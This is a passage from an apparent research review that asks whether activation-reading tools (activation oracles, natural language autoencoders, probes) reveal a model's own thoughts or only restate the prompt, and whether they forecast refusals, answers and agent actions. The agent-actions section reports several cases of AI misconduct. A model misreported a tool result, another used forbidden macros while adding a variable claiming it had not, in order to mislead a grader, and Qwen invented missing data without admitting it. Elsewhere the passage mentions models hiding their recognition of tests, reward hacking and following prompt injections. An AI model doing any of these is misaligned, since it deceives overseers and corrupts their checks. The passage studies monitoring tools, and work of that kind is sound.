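When the inverter had every token's activations, Llama 3's answers from the rebuilt text again averaged 0.64, the same as the LatentQA verbalizer that read the activations directly. With only one token's activation, the rebuilt text was less accurate and the average was about 0.3. Patchscopes averaged higher, at 0.38, when it used many layers and many outputs, but only about 0.1 with one layer and one output.

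In principle, the inverter could include some of the target's own conclusions in its copy of the prompt. Li and colleagues think this unlikely because its training rewards only exact reconstruction, and that seems right. So a verbalizer could get most or all of its score on these tasks by recovering the prompt and answering from it. Likewise, if the activations at the end of the lock question contain the question itself, a verbalizer could make any forecast of behavior that a reader of the prompt could make.

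### Facts that only one of the models knows

To tell whether a verbalizer's answers come from its own knowledge or the target model's, researchers need facts that only one of the two models has learned. A verbalizer from another model family would have learned somewhat different facts, but when Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama 3's activations, its accuracy did not exceed 0.20 on any of the six kinds of fact.

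The researchers therefore created PersonaQA, a set of fictional people, each with a country of origin and a favorite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They fine-tuned the target model on biographies of these people and interviews with them, then recorded its activations on prompts that named a person but left out the facts. The verbalizer had none of this training, so it should need the target's activations to answer correctly.

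In the original version, the facts fit the stereotypes associated with each name, so a model can often guess them. PersonaQA-Shuffled assigns the same facts at random. PersonaQA-Fantasy uses invented people with invented attributes. The table shows the average accuracy over the six attributes for Llama 3, in percent.

| Who has learned the facts | Text only | LatentQA verbalizer | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
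| Target only, original version | 15 | 33 | 23 |
| Target only, Shuffled | 1 | 3.5 | 12 |
| Target only, Fantasy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Target and verbalizer, Fantasy | – | 24 | 35 |
| Verbalizer only, Fantasy | – | 27 | 37 |

On the original version, the LatentQA verbalizer named the right country 72 percent of the time, twice as often as the text-only model. That lead may reflect short answers rather than access to the target's knowledge, because the scoring looks only at the first 20 tokens of an answer and, as Li and colleagues point out, LatentQA training teaches a model to answer briefly. On the shuffled version, the verbalizer's accuracy on countries was 3 percent. Li and colleagues also found that answers read from a target trained on the shuffled facts matched the original, stereotyped facts better than the shuffled ones. Patchscopes got most of its 12 percent accuracy from sports and board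 games, which they attribute to luck, since there are only so many common sports and Patchscopes had one output per layer in which to name the right one.

A score of zero on the fantasy version could also mean that the facts weren't in the activations. The target had learned them, but a fact stored in the weights may not appear at the layers and tokens that a verbalizer reads. Li and colleagues therefore trained a linear probe on a larger fantasy set with at most ten possible answers per attribute. The probe was right 18 to 38 percent of the time, so some of the information was probably there, though weakly. When they taught the verbalizer the invented facts as well, the LatentQA version was about as accurate as the probe.

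The last row of the table makes that improvement less impressive. For this test, the researchers taught the facts to the verbalizer and used a target that had never encountered them, so a faithful verbalizer would have scored zero. Instead, both methods scored slightly higher than they had when the target knew the facts too. The correct answers came from the verbalizer's own memory or, in some cases perhaps, from its lucky guesses among a short list of invented foods and drinks.

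This matters for behavior because a verbalizer usually starts out as a copy of the target model, so it shares the target's habits as well as its knowledge. If it recovers the lock question from the activation and would refuse to answer, its prediction that the target will decline is likely to be right, even if the activation contains only the question. The text-only commentary described earlier can detect this, provided the same model writes it.

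### The reply from activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues addressed this objection in the paper that introduced activation oracles. The original PersonaQA data isn't public, so they rebuilt only the shuffled version, with guidance from the dataset's creators. It has 100 people, with 500 biographies and interviews for each. The target model read "My name is" and a name, and the oracle then had to answer questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?" The oracle had trained only on activations from the original model, not the fine-tuned copy.

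On three open models, the oracles were correct about 14 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for the same models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent.

In the earlier experiment, Li and colleagues trained their verbalizer on the LatentQA questions alone, while the oracles also learned from yes-or-no questions and from predicting surrounding text. Adding these datasets raised accuracy on the open models, so the broader training explains at least part of the difference. In two thirds of the yes-or-no examples, the oracle received a single activation, because many of those questions "become solvable via text inversion" when it gets the full sequence.

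Other differences are harder to assess. The oracles read activations from halfway through the target, while Li and colleagues averaged over layers 1 to 15. The target models also differed, and one of them, Llama 3.3, has 70 billion parameters. The Claude oracle differed from the other oracles in several ways, including that the researchers updated all of its weights instead of training a small add-on. Its score was about the same whichever datasets it trained on, so broader training doesn't explain the 35 percent.

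The 14 percent score is evidence against the view that verbalizers only recover the prompt. The answer existed only in the weights, as with the secret word in the Taboo game, and shuffling had removed the stereotypes. Popular answers could account for part of the score, since shuffling doesn't change how many of the 100 people like football, but many answers apply to only three to five people. But an oracle with this score is wrong about six times out of seven, and Karvonen and colleagues note that it often answers even when its confidence is low.

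They argue that the low score may be partly due to the target model. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80 percent of open questions about the people correctly, but only about 55 percent of yes-or-no questions, which is close to chance. The facts may therefore be only loosely present in the activations. For Llama and Qwen, the oracles did better on the yes-or-no questions than the models whose activations they read. Such an oracle could correctly report the facts stored in the target and still mispredict the target's answers.

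### Explanations that learned to guess the next words

An NLA isn't given a question, so it has one less source of guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that this makes its statements stronger evidence. An oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian can produce a plausible answer from the question alone. Similarly, when the researchers asked one of their own oracles about a request to bypass electronic locks, it produced a made-up rationale about memorable brand names. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) also leaves out the question and uses an inverter that turns the last token's activation into text.

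An NLA learns from text how to write about what a model is thinking. For the first round of training, known as the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave snippets of text, without activations, to Claude Opus 4.5. They asked it to name the four or five most important features that a language model would use to predict what comes next, focusing on what the model "must be 'thinking about'" at that point. For example, when a passage on Korean history broke off at "Annals of the Jos", Claude wrote that the name of the dynasty had to be completed. The verbalizer then learned to produce such descriptions from activations.

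The researchers acknowledge that their prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. They used mostly ordinary text instead of chats so that Claude would not have to guess what an assistant was thinking. This may reduce the bias, but the verbalizer still starts by imitating a reader who guesses the next words and presents those guesses as the model's thoughts.

An NLA's statement about what the model expects may therefore be the verbalizer's own prediction. In the couplet about the carrot, any competent language model that had recovered "carrot" and "grab it" from the activation could have predicted that a rabbit would follow. When the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference, the rhyme changed about half the time. This shows that the added direction affects the output, but not whether the verbalizer decoded "rabbit"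 from the activation or inferred it from "carrot" and "grab it".

Activation oracles get similar training. About 600,000 of the million training examples for the open-model oracles involve predicting surrounding text, and in half of those the oracle predicts the words that come next. The Claude oracle's text-prediction training covered only earlier words.

The main training of an NLA could in principle correct errors from the warm start. The post *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* tested this by tampering with the warm start of NLAs for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one version, every description ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The main training removed the sentence within 100 of about 780 steps. In another version, the researchers told Claude to make every statement about the text false. After the main training, only 0.7 percent of this NLA's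 claims were plausible given the text, yet it explained 68 percent of the variance in the activations, almost as much as the 70 percent explained by an NLA with a normal warm start.

The normal NLA also did badly, falling from 21 percent after the warm start to 7.6 percent. These were small NLAs with little training data, and the post gives much better figures for Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, such as 64 percent for claims about the theme. False descriptions may have worked so well partly because Claude usually still quoted the last words of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which deals with those last words, explained 67 percent of the variance.

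The two kinds of tampering had different results because training removes a sentence that is the same in every explanation, since it gives the reconstructor no information. A false sentence can survive if it varies with the text. Similarly, "the model suspects a test" could survive because it appears on prompts that look like tests, which helps the reconstructor infer the type of prompt. It would then be an input claim worded as a cognition claim, and it would predict behavior about as well as "this prompt looks like a test."

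### Does the length limit rule out restatement?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected that an NLA might learn to copy out its input, since this would also allow good reconstruction. They argue that it cannot copy the whole input, because an explanation has fewer than 500 tokens and the training contexts are longer. They suggest that, with so little space, describing the model's internal processing may help reconstruction more than quoting the text. They do see partial inversion, with some explanations quoting whole sentences word for word, and concede that more training could make it worse.

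The argument rules out a full copy of a long text, but not a summary. The warm-start descriptions are at most 200 words long, and Claude wrote them from the text alone. In the post on robustness, a reconstructor that read Claude's ordinary descriptions explained 61 percent of the variance, compared with 70 percent for the finished NLA. Those descriptions also contain guesses about the next words, but none of their content came from the activations.

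The limit also applies to the training contexts, while many of the prompts that researchers want to explain are short. The lock question is much shorter than 500 tokens. Even for a long prompt, a brief restatement such as "The user asks how to bypass a lock" is enough to forecast a refusal.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and tracked several scores over 500 steps. One score measured how often an explanation mentioned a plausible technique for a math problem that the model had to solve without writing out its reasoning. This score rose early in training and then declined, although reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that details useful for reconstruction displaced details useful to an auditor. This result is the opposite of what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hoped for, at least for this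 kind of information.

Another of their results suggests that explanations can be more useful than the text, at least to some readers. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the questions, Qwen was more accurate when it read a few NLA explanations than when it read the text. A verbatim copy of the text could not have had this effect. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate still from the text alone, so the information was already in the text, and the explanations made it easier for Qwen to use. Qwen's activations may contain conclusions that Qwen can't state when asked. The verbalizer may also have learned to mention such things from its warm start. A good control would be to train a copy of Qwen to write the same descriptions from the text.

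Bazzani and Mossing also changed what the explanation has to reveal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used transcripts of about 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside one option in each, and tested whether explanations revealed if the square marked the right answers, which is a fact about the text. In Bazzani and Mossing's version, the square marks the right answer 30 times and then a wrong one. When the model gets the last question wrong, a judge has to tell from the explanation whether the square caused the error. The researchers check this by removing the square and running the model again. The score on this test stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of their changes to the training recipe clearly raised it.

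## How well do explanations forecast refusals, answers and actions?

When the prompt stays unchanged, researchers can often forecast a refusal or a multiple-choice answer by reading activations just before the reply begins. But most of these forecasts come from probes, and the few that come from written explanations are rarely compared with forecasts made from the transcript alone. The evidence on longer replies is weaker, and there seems to be very little on AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps.

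### Refusals

Many chat models begin their refusals with the same few words, so the first token's probabilities can be used to forecast a refusal. *SDialog* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B gave the token "I", as in "I can't", an average probability of 0.95 on harmful requests. On harmless requests, the most likely first token was "Here", at 0.26. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes a "refusal metric" from earlier work that adds up the first-token probabilities of a fixed list of refusal openings. The metric needs one pass through the prompt and no probe or verbalizer, so it is a natural baseline for any explanation that predicts a refusal.

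Probes can give similar warnings. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) trained probes on activations from the input alone to predict when a model would refuse, comply with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around its safety training) or ignore a required output format. Few of the warnings were false alarms. But a probe trained this way may only be detecting the type of prompt.

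When a small model can't answer a factual question correctly, it either refuses or makes something up. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested whether a linear probe on the last prompt token's activations could predict which of the two was coming. The baselines were four classifiers given only features of the question, such as its words, length and subject. The 784 questions included obscure facts and events from after the models' training data ends. The probe's accuracy was 7.4 percentage points above the best baseline for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points above it for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B the margin was only 2.2 points, which is within the noise, but on two other question sets it was 18 to 25 points.

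These margins are evidence that the activations contain information about the coming refusal that is hard to get from simple features of the question. Kazei notes that the margins are slightly inflated because the probe's score is the best of 29 layers, while the baseline's is the best of only four classifiers. No baseline used a language model to read the question, and one that did might narrow the gap.

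The probe may have been detecting the model's preparation of its first word. When Kazei pushed Qwen's activations in the direction of refusal, every reply that would have been a wrong answer began like a refusal, usually with "As". Only about a third of these replies were refusals, and the rest went on to answer. Forcing the opening word without changing the activations produced refusals at the same rate. Predicting that a reply will begin like a refusal is therefore different from predicting that the model will refuse, and a researcher who scores only the first few words could confuse the two.

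The same data show that a correct forecast can come with a wrong reason. Suppose a tool had explained Qwen's activations with "The model does not know the answer and will decline." This explanation would have looked right for all 147 of Qwen's refusals, since they were all on questions about events after its training data ended. But Qwen answered another 246 such questions wrongly, and it got about two thirds of the obscure older questions wrong without refusing any of them, so not knowing the answer is not enough to make it refuse. Kazei attributes the refusals to cues that a question is about recent events, such as the year that nearly all of these questions name. Those cues can't be the full reason either, since the 246 questions that Qwen answered wrongly had similar ones.

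In the lock example, a tool could have given any of these explanations:

- The model thinks this request is a test and will decline.
- The model suspects a burglary and will decline.
- The model has learned to refuse questions about locks and will decline.

If the model refuses, three explanations that give different reasons but all end with "and will decline" get the same credit, because "will decline" is enough to predict the refusal. Deleting "and will decline" before the predictor sees the explanation helps only a little, because "suspects a burglary" also suggests a refusal. To tell the reasons apart, researchers need outcomes for which the reasons lead to different predictions, such as the model's reply when the user proves that they own the lock.

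### Answers

Some explanations contain nearly everything needed to forecast a multiple-choice answer. Sood, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, audited two published NLAs, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model. The prompts were opinion-survey questions with some pressure toward one option, such as a statement that most people had chosen option C. Each NLA explained the activation at the prompt's last token. A simple classifier trained on the words and word pairs in these explanations predicted which of the two most common answers the model would give, with an AUROC of at least 0.98.

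This high score doesn't measure uplift, because the prompt already contains the question and the pressure. Sood did compare the explanations with the question text, but only for a different outcome, whether the pressure had changed the answer. The score also doesn't show that a person could make the same forecast, because the classifier had learned from labelled examples which words go with which answer, and an ordinary reader hasn't. In another part of the audit, Sood planted a telltale word in one explanation of each pair and showed the pairs to a language-model judge. The judge picked the right one in 43 percent of the pairs for Qwen and 70.5 percent for Gemma, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

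As with refusals, the explanations were much better at predicting what the model would answer than at showing why. Their AUROC for detecting whether the pressure had changed the answer was 0.58 to 0.60, and the answer alone did about as well. A linear probe on the same activations reached 0.68 for one kind of pressure and 0.86 for another, so the activations contained information that the explanations left out.

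Another group of researchers got much worse forecasts from an activation oracle. They tested the published oracle for Qwen3-32B on two-option questions that the model normally answered with A but answered with B when the prompt hinted at the user's preference. The oracle predicted the coming letter from the tokens just before the reply with an AUROC of only 0.55. Given the activations of the entire reply, it detected the hint's influence with an AUROC of 0.60. A probe scored 0.77, but the researchers tested it on its own training data, so this is probably too high.

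The 0.60 isn't a forecast, because the entire reply includes the answer. In this set, the letter alone would have separated the two groups perfectly, which makes the score look even worse. But there were only ten prompts with the hint and ten without. If each prompt counts once, the standard error is about 0.13, so the results are compatible with either guessing or moderate ability.

The same researchers asked the oracle to predict the answers to arithmetic problems before the model wrote them. The oracle kept answering "10" and "12", even when the right answer was 138 or −8,369. It did somewhat better at predicting the next tokens in a chain of reasoning, scoring about 38 percent, compared with 30 percent for a language model given the same short stretch of text. However, the activations may have contained traces of earlier reasoning that the language model wasn't given.

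It is hard to know why the NLAs did so much better than the oracle at predicting answers. The target models and questions differed, and the oracle had to name the letter itself, while a trained classifier decoded it from the NLAs' explanations. The layer may also matter. The oracle read activations from halfway through the model, but in Kazei's experiments with Qwen, the signal of a coming refusal was strongest at the last layer, right before the model produces its first word.

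An oracle's forecast also depends on the wording of the question. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their NLAs into oracles, simple rewordings shifted the scores by about 10 percent in either direction. In one, they replaced "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with a question about whether the assistant had acted out of ethical concern. A researcher who tries several wordings and reports only the best one will overstate how well the oracle forecasts.

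An explanation can give a believable account of the model's thinking and still mislead a predictor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt with a formula that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number. The NLA explanations mention the reward and a suspicion that this is a test, but they present odd and even answers as both still under consideration. A predictor who took this literally would give an even number a probability of about one half, for a log loss of about 1 bit per answer. A predictor who knew how the model usually answers would have almost no loss. The explanations may have been accurate for the tokens they describe if the model settled on an answer later. The part about the reward would have helped the forecast, but that information was already in the system prompt.

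### The five NLA evaluations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe their five evaluations, introduced earlier, as tests of whether explanations can be used to predict model behavior. But they chose settings where they could anticipate what an activation would contain, then checked whether the explanation mentioned it, which is different from forecasting an unseen output. The evaluation with the black squares, for instance, tests for a fact about the text.

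On the classification task, the score for Opus 4.6 rose only from 83 to 86 percent, so most of the performance seems to have been there before the NLA was rewarded for good reconstruction. The warm start may have been enough to produce it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the gain may also be small because the activation lacks the relevant information, the evaluation is noisy, or the information is hard to put into words.

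The NLA for Opus 4.6 did best on four of the five evaluations, although it reconstructed activations less well than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models. The researchers caution that differences between the target models make this result hard to interpret. Still, it shows that when one model's NLA has a better reconstruction score than another's, its explanations aren't necessarily more informative. None of the five scores shows uplift, because the full input alone would probably be enough for all of these tasks.

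### Asking the model afterward

If an explanation claims that "the model thinks this is a test", one could also check it more directly by letting the model reply, asking it "Was that a test?" and predicting that it will say yes. The answer is held-out behavior, and it seems closer to the claimed belief than a refusal is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider asking such questions as an alternative to NLAs for detecting whether a model suspects a test, and give two reasons for preferring NLAs. The same reasons make the model's answers a doubtful standard for judging explanations.

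One problem is that the question invites the model to make a new inference. The model may have treated the request about the lock as ordinary, but when asked, it can reread the conversation, notice that the details look artificial and answer "yes". A false explanation would then pass the check. Asking another language model the same question about the same transcript would help detect this. If that model also says yes, the target's answer is weak evidence of what it believed earlier.

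The model may also answer dishonestly. If it recognized the test but had learned to hide this, it would say no when asked, and a true explanation would fail. A true explanation could also fail because the model is unable to report some of what it represents, as Qwen3-8B seemed to be with an author's age and native language.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a verbalizer is less likely to make new inferences because it sees one activation instead of the whole conversation. The inversion experiments by Li and colleagues partly support this, but a verbalizer that recovers only "bypass an electronic lock" can infer a suspicion from that phrase.

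### Longer replies

The more a model writes before the outcome, the more chances the outcome has to change. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* found that probes on the input did worse when the output was longer. Reasoning models are especially hard to predict because the same prompt can lead them to different decisions.

In the most detailed study of this, published in June 2026, Kortukov and colleagues used probes that make a new forecast after each sentence of the model's reasoning. Three of the six datasets offered two options, for example one that would gain the model more wealth and one that would not. The other three had free-form answers and tested whether the model complied with harmful requests, followed instructions hidden in a document (prompt injection) or sided with users who were in the wrong (sycophancy). The researchers trained each probe on 100 prompts and tested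 it on 100 others.

The probes identified the more likely behavior 64 to 91 percent of the time, and more than 70 percent of the time in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. Their probability estimates were typically off by 10 to 20 percentage points on the free-form datasets and 20 to 30 points on the others. These figures need a baseline because one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, complied with only 16 percent of the harmful requests, so always forecasting a refusal would be right for most prompts. Kortukov and colleagues found that the probes' probability estimates were better than both random guesses and the average rate in each dataset in every case. The main results don't include a comparison with a predictor that reads the same unfinished reasoning as text.

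A probe trained on final answers forecasts poorly, as described earlier, and the researchers conclude from this that models have two kinds of features. Detection features respond to a behavior that is already in the text, while prediction features respond to one that is likely to come. The researchers suggest that prediction features "capture the model's intentions", which goes further than the evidence. A sentence such as "This could hurt someone" makes a refusal more likely, and a probe could learn to respond to sentences like that whether or not the model had formed an intention. The distinction is still useful for reading explanations. A phrase like "declining a dangerous request" is a forecast only if it describes what the model is about to do, rather than what it has just written.

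The researchers also used the forecasts to control the models. At each step, the model generated several possible next sentences, and they used a slightly stronger probe to select the one with the highest or lowest forecast of compliance. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 normally complied with 70 percent of the harmful requests. Always selecting the highest forecast raised this to about 90 percent, and always selecting the lowest reduced it to 29 percent. But a classifier given only the text of the candidate sentences might have worked too, since a sentence such as "I shouldn't help with this" makes the outcome fairly obvious.

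In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) tried to forecast the answer's activations instead of a particular behavior. They sampled four answers to each of 500,000 prompts from Qwen3.5-9B, averaged the activations over each answer, and trained networks to predict these averages from the prompt's activations. They then applied behavior probes to the predicted activations. On prompts known to produce unexpected behavior, this method forecast all four groups of behaviors, including deception and self-harm, better than a probe applied directly to the prompt's activations. Some of the gains were small, and both methods used activations, so neither is a transcript-only baseline.

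He and Jiralerspong also found that activations from an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, were almost as useful for predicting the answer activations of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 as those models' own activations were. An average answer seems to depend mostly on what the prompt asks and how chat models generally reply, and much less on anything specific to the model answering. They tested this on average activations and not on behaviors, so a model's unusual habits could still depend on its own internals. Explanations of another model's activations would make a good control. If they forecast the target's behavior as well as explanations of its own activations do, the forecasts aren't evidence about the target's own beliefs or intentions.

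### Replies in the wrong language

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA on five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and counted how often the explanations mentioned each language. The explanations persistently mentioned the language of the coming reply well before the model wrote anything in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

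Early mentions of the right language are hard to explain as guesses by the verbalizer from obvious clues. In the Russian case, the prompt mentioned vodka, but explanations of tokens before that word already referred to Russian, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The explanations led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, with foreign-language prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language, and they later found such data.

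Training on such data could teach a model to look for faint signs that a prompt is a translation. A strong reader might notice the same signs, as Claude Opus 4.8 did when it judged the native language of essay writers. A useful check would therefore be to give a language model the five prompts without the explanations and ask which language the user probably speaks.

A larger problem is that all five transcripts contain a switch, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report checking any in which the model correctly replied in English. The low counts for other languages show that the NLA doesn't mention foreign languages at random, but they don't show how often it mentions Russian before an ordinary English reply. If the model often represents a user as a Russian speaker and still answers in English, these mentions are poor forecasts of a switch.

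Suppose that one reply in 1,000 switches language, and that the explanations mention the right language before every switch but also persistently mention some foreign language before 2 percent of normal replies. In 100,000 conversations, there would be 100 switches and 1,998 false alarms, so only about 5 percent of the warnings would be followed by a switch. The five transcripts are good evidence for the researchers' diagnosis of the fault, but they can't be used to estimate how reliable such warnings would be.

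### Actions by agents

It would be useful to forecast that an agent is about to delete a file, cheat on a task or report a false result, but the closest work using explanations examines actions already under way or finished.

In the rigged calculator example, the tool returned 492, but Claude Opus 4.6 ignored it and gave its own answer, 491. The NLA explanations mention deception and an incorrect result only at the token where the model writes the misreported answer, so a predictor reading the explanations of earlier tokens would have had no reason to expect deception. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that the model noticed the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive. Earlier explanations suggest that the model had already calculated 491, which makes it a plausible forecast for the final report. But a predictor could also get 491 by doing the sum, and would still need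 to know whether the model will trust its own answer or the tool's.

In a training transcript from another model, Claude Mythos Preview, the task forbade macros (small automated scripts), but the model used one anyway and added a variable stating that it had not. The explanations describe this variable as a way to mislead the grader. This is interesting evidence about a motive, but the researchers were reading a finished transcript, so it doesn't show that the explanations would have predicted the cheating before the model chose to use a macro.

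Bazzani and Mossing built a more systematic test from 62 office tasks, such as looking up an identifier or finding a citation, that were impossible because required information was missing. They kept the cases in which Qwen3-8B reliably invented the missing value without admitting it, then applied NLAs to activations from the invented part. A judge checked the explanations for signs that the information was made up, such as the phrase "mock license records". The judge raised a false alarm on only about 1 percent of transcripts without an invention. The results varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use this test to compare NLAs.

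In this test, the text that the NLA explains already contains the invented value. To test forecasting, one could take the activation right after the tool fails, before Qwen writes its report, and predict whether Qwen will invent a value or admit the failure. The test would also need tasks on which Qwen sometimes admits the failure, because a predictor who knew how the current cases were selected could forecast an invention every time. For the transcript-only baseline, a predictor would read just the task and the error message.

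Probes have come somewhat closer to forecasting actions. The prompt-injection dataset used by Kortukov and colleagues tests whether a model will follow an instruction hidden in the material it is given, a danger for agents that read web pages or emails. But each case is a single reply, without tools or later steps. He and Jiralerspong propose using their method to anticipate reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded, but they leave this for future work.

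## Do explanations help a predictor who has already read the transcript?

Few of these researchers compared a tool's forecasts with those of a capable reader who had only the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues did so in August 2026, with about 2,800 questions on two target models. Each question described something odd that a model had done, and Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether a specific edit to the prompt would greatly change how often it happened. Its predictions were no better when it could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE.

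The questions come from CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a pipeline in which language-model agents look for strange behavior in a target model and run experiments to find the cause. In most earlier work, researchers planted a cue in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, so they knew in advance what might have influenced the model. CHIVE mostly uses real conversations, where the cause could be almost anything in the text.

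### From an odd answer to a testable claim

The pipeline has four steps:

1. Sample. The target model answers each of 4,714 prompts thirty times. About nine in ten prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. In one of them, a user wanted Gemma-3-27B to explain a 50-line animation script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`.
2. Screen. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the thirty responses and flags unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30 percent of them. Here, Gemma misstated the function's range in 26 of the 30 responses. It claimed that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11.
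3. Investigate. An agent, also running on Opus 4.6, tests possible causes by editing the prompt and collecting thirty new responses each time. When it renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.
4. Verify. A language-model judge reads the record of experiments, usually 10 to 15 of them, and scores how well they support the agent's explanation. Investigations that score below 8 out of 10 don't go into the evaluation.

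The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by its first parameter, rounds down and adds the second, so "max" is not the maximum. The agent concluded that Gemma relied on the names instead of the arithmetic, and other edits support this. The error rate was 57 percent with the names "upper" and "lower", which also suggest limits, and 20 percent with "range" and "offset". Removing the rest of the script made almost no difference, and a comment explaining what the parameters do reduced the error rate only from 87 to 73 percent.

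Karvonen and colleagues find such explanations compelling but don't treat them as the truth, since a language model wrote them and many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. In the same investigation, for example, the agent rejected the idea that Gemma was reluctant to point out a bug, yet asking Gemma to look for bugs cut the error rate from 87 to 43 percent. The evaluation therefore uses only the measured effects of the edits.

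Each investigation supplies up to four claims that an edit would change the behavior rate by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers label a claim true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points, label it false if the change was at most 15, and discard it otherwise. The claim about renaming the parameters is true, since that edit changed the rate by 83 points, and the claim about removing the surrounding script is false. The claim about the request to look for bugs is discarded because the request changed the rate by 44 points. False claims are usually plausible, because they come from hypotheses that the agent thought worth testing.

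Three filters then remove claims that a reader could not reasonably be expected to judge. The strictest filter removes behaviors with only a vague cause, such as a combination of story elements that makes the model choose a particular name for a character. The other two remove effects that a second agent could not reproduce and edits that changed several things at once. After filtering and balancing, 1,294 of 4,433 claims remained for Gemma and 1,497 of 4,041 for Qwen3-8B, the other target model.

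### The result

The predictor reads the transcript and the claim, then gives the probability that the claim is true. In the tool conditions, it can first make up to five calls that read the target's activations without changing them. In each call to the activation oracle, the predictor selects a stretch of the transcript and asks a question about it. With the NLA or the SAE, it selects up to 32 tokens per call. The NLA returns an explanation of the activation at each token, and the SAE returns the labels of the 15 most active features at each token.

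The table shows the AUROC for the claims about Gemma, with Opus 4.8 and two predictors from other companies.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With AO | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the nine tool scores is higher than the same predictor's transcript-only score. For Opus and GPT-5.5, the differences are small. Gemini did much worse with the NLA and the SAE, so the same outputs can lower one predictor's score much more than another's. Including GPT-5.5 and Gemini also matters because Claude models found the behaviors and wrote the claims, which could have given Opus an unfair advantage from the transcript alone.

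The accuracy results are similar. With only the transcript, Opus was right about 73 percent of the true claims and 74 percent of the false ones. With the NLA added, it was right about 63 percent of the true claims and 81 percent of the false ones, and its overall accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points. On Qwen3-8B, too, no tool predictor improved on the baseline.

This result could simply mean that the predictor used the tools badly, so Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of calls from two to ten and the tokens per call from 16 to 64. With Opus and the Gemma claims, the change in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95 percent confidence interval included zero. At the standard setting, the sweep gives a change of −0.012 for the NLA, while the table above implies −0.006, so differences of this size are probably noise.

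For transcripts shorter than 800 tokens, the researchers gave the predictor the NLA explanation of every token, so that it could not miss a useful one by looking in the wrong place. They also rewrote the instructions by hand and had Claude Fable 5 optimize the prompts and settings for each tool overnight. None of these changes produced any uplift, even though such tuning usually inflates a tool's score by keeping whichever version happened to do best.

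The tools also added nothing on all 4,433 unfiltered claims about Gemma, where scores were a few points lower, so the filters don't explain the result. The researchers then repeated the whole procedure on Qwen3-8B with written reasoning switched on. The transcript-only AUROC rose to 0.87, compared with 0.81 without reasoning, presumably because the reasoning gives the predictor more information. Even on the 933 claims where the baseline predictor was unsure, with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, no tool helped.

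These checks make a large benefit very unlikely for these tools and behaviors, but a very small one is still possible. When the researchers compared two predictors on about 1,500 claims, the confidence interval extended about 0.02 in either direction, so a smaller gain would be hard to detect.

### Why the tools didn't help

NLA explanations changed Opus's yes-or-no answer on 16 percent of the true claims and 10 percent of the false ones. More than four fifths of these changes were toward "the edit will have no effect", so accuracy fell on true claims and rose on false ones. The oracle and the SAE shifted answers in the same direction, though less strongly. A general shift toward "no effect" hardly changes the AUROC, and the tools did not help Opus tell which edits would matter.

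Two examples suggest how the drift arises. Karvonen and colleagues chose them from earlier runs to illustrate the pattern, so they don't show how common it is. In one, a user had asked for a good small model to build a chatbot, and Gemma recommended MiniLM, which cannot generate text. The proposed edit added a reminder that the chatbot must answer in natural language. None of the NLA explanations mentioned the difference between models that generate text and models that don't. Opus inferred that the reminder would have nothing to act on and lowered its probability of an effect from 0.50 to 0.25, and the edit did turn out to have no effect.

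In the other case, a user asked for a short script introduction for the tabloid headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected". Gemma wrote a story about the actor's secret charity work. Replacing "Crew" with "Fans" removed the charity work from the story, apparently because Gemma had interpreted the original headline as describing a gift to particular people. The NLA explanation at "Crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show. Opus again took the omission as a sign that the word didn't matter and, this time wrongly, lowered its probability of a change from 0.34 to 0.20.

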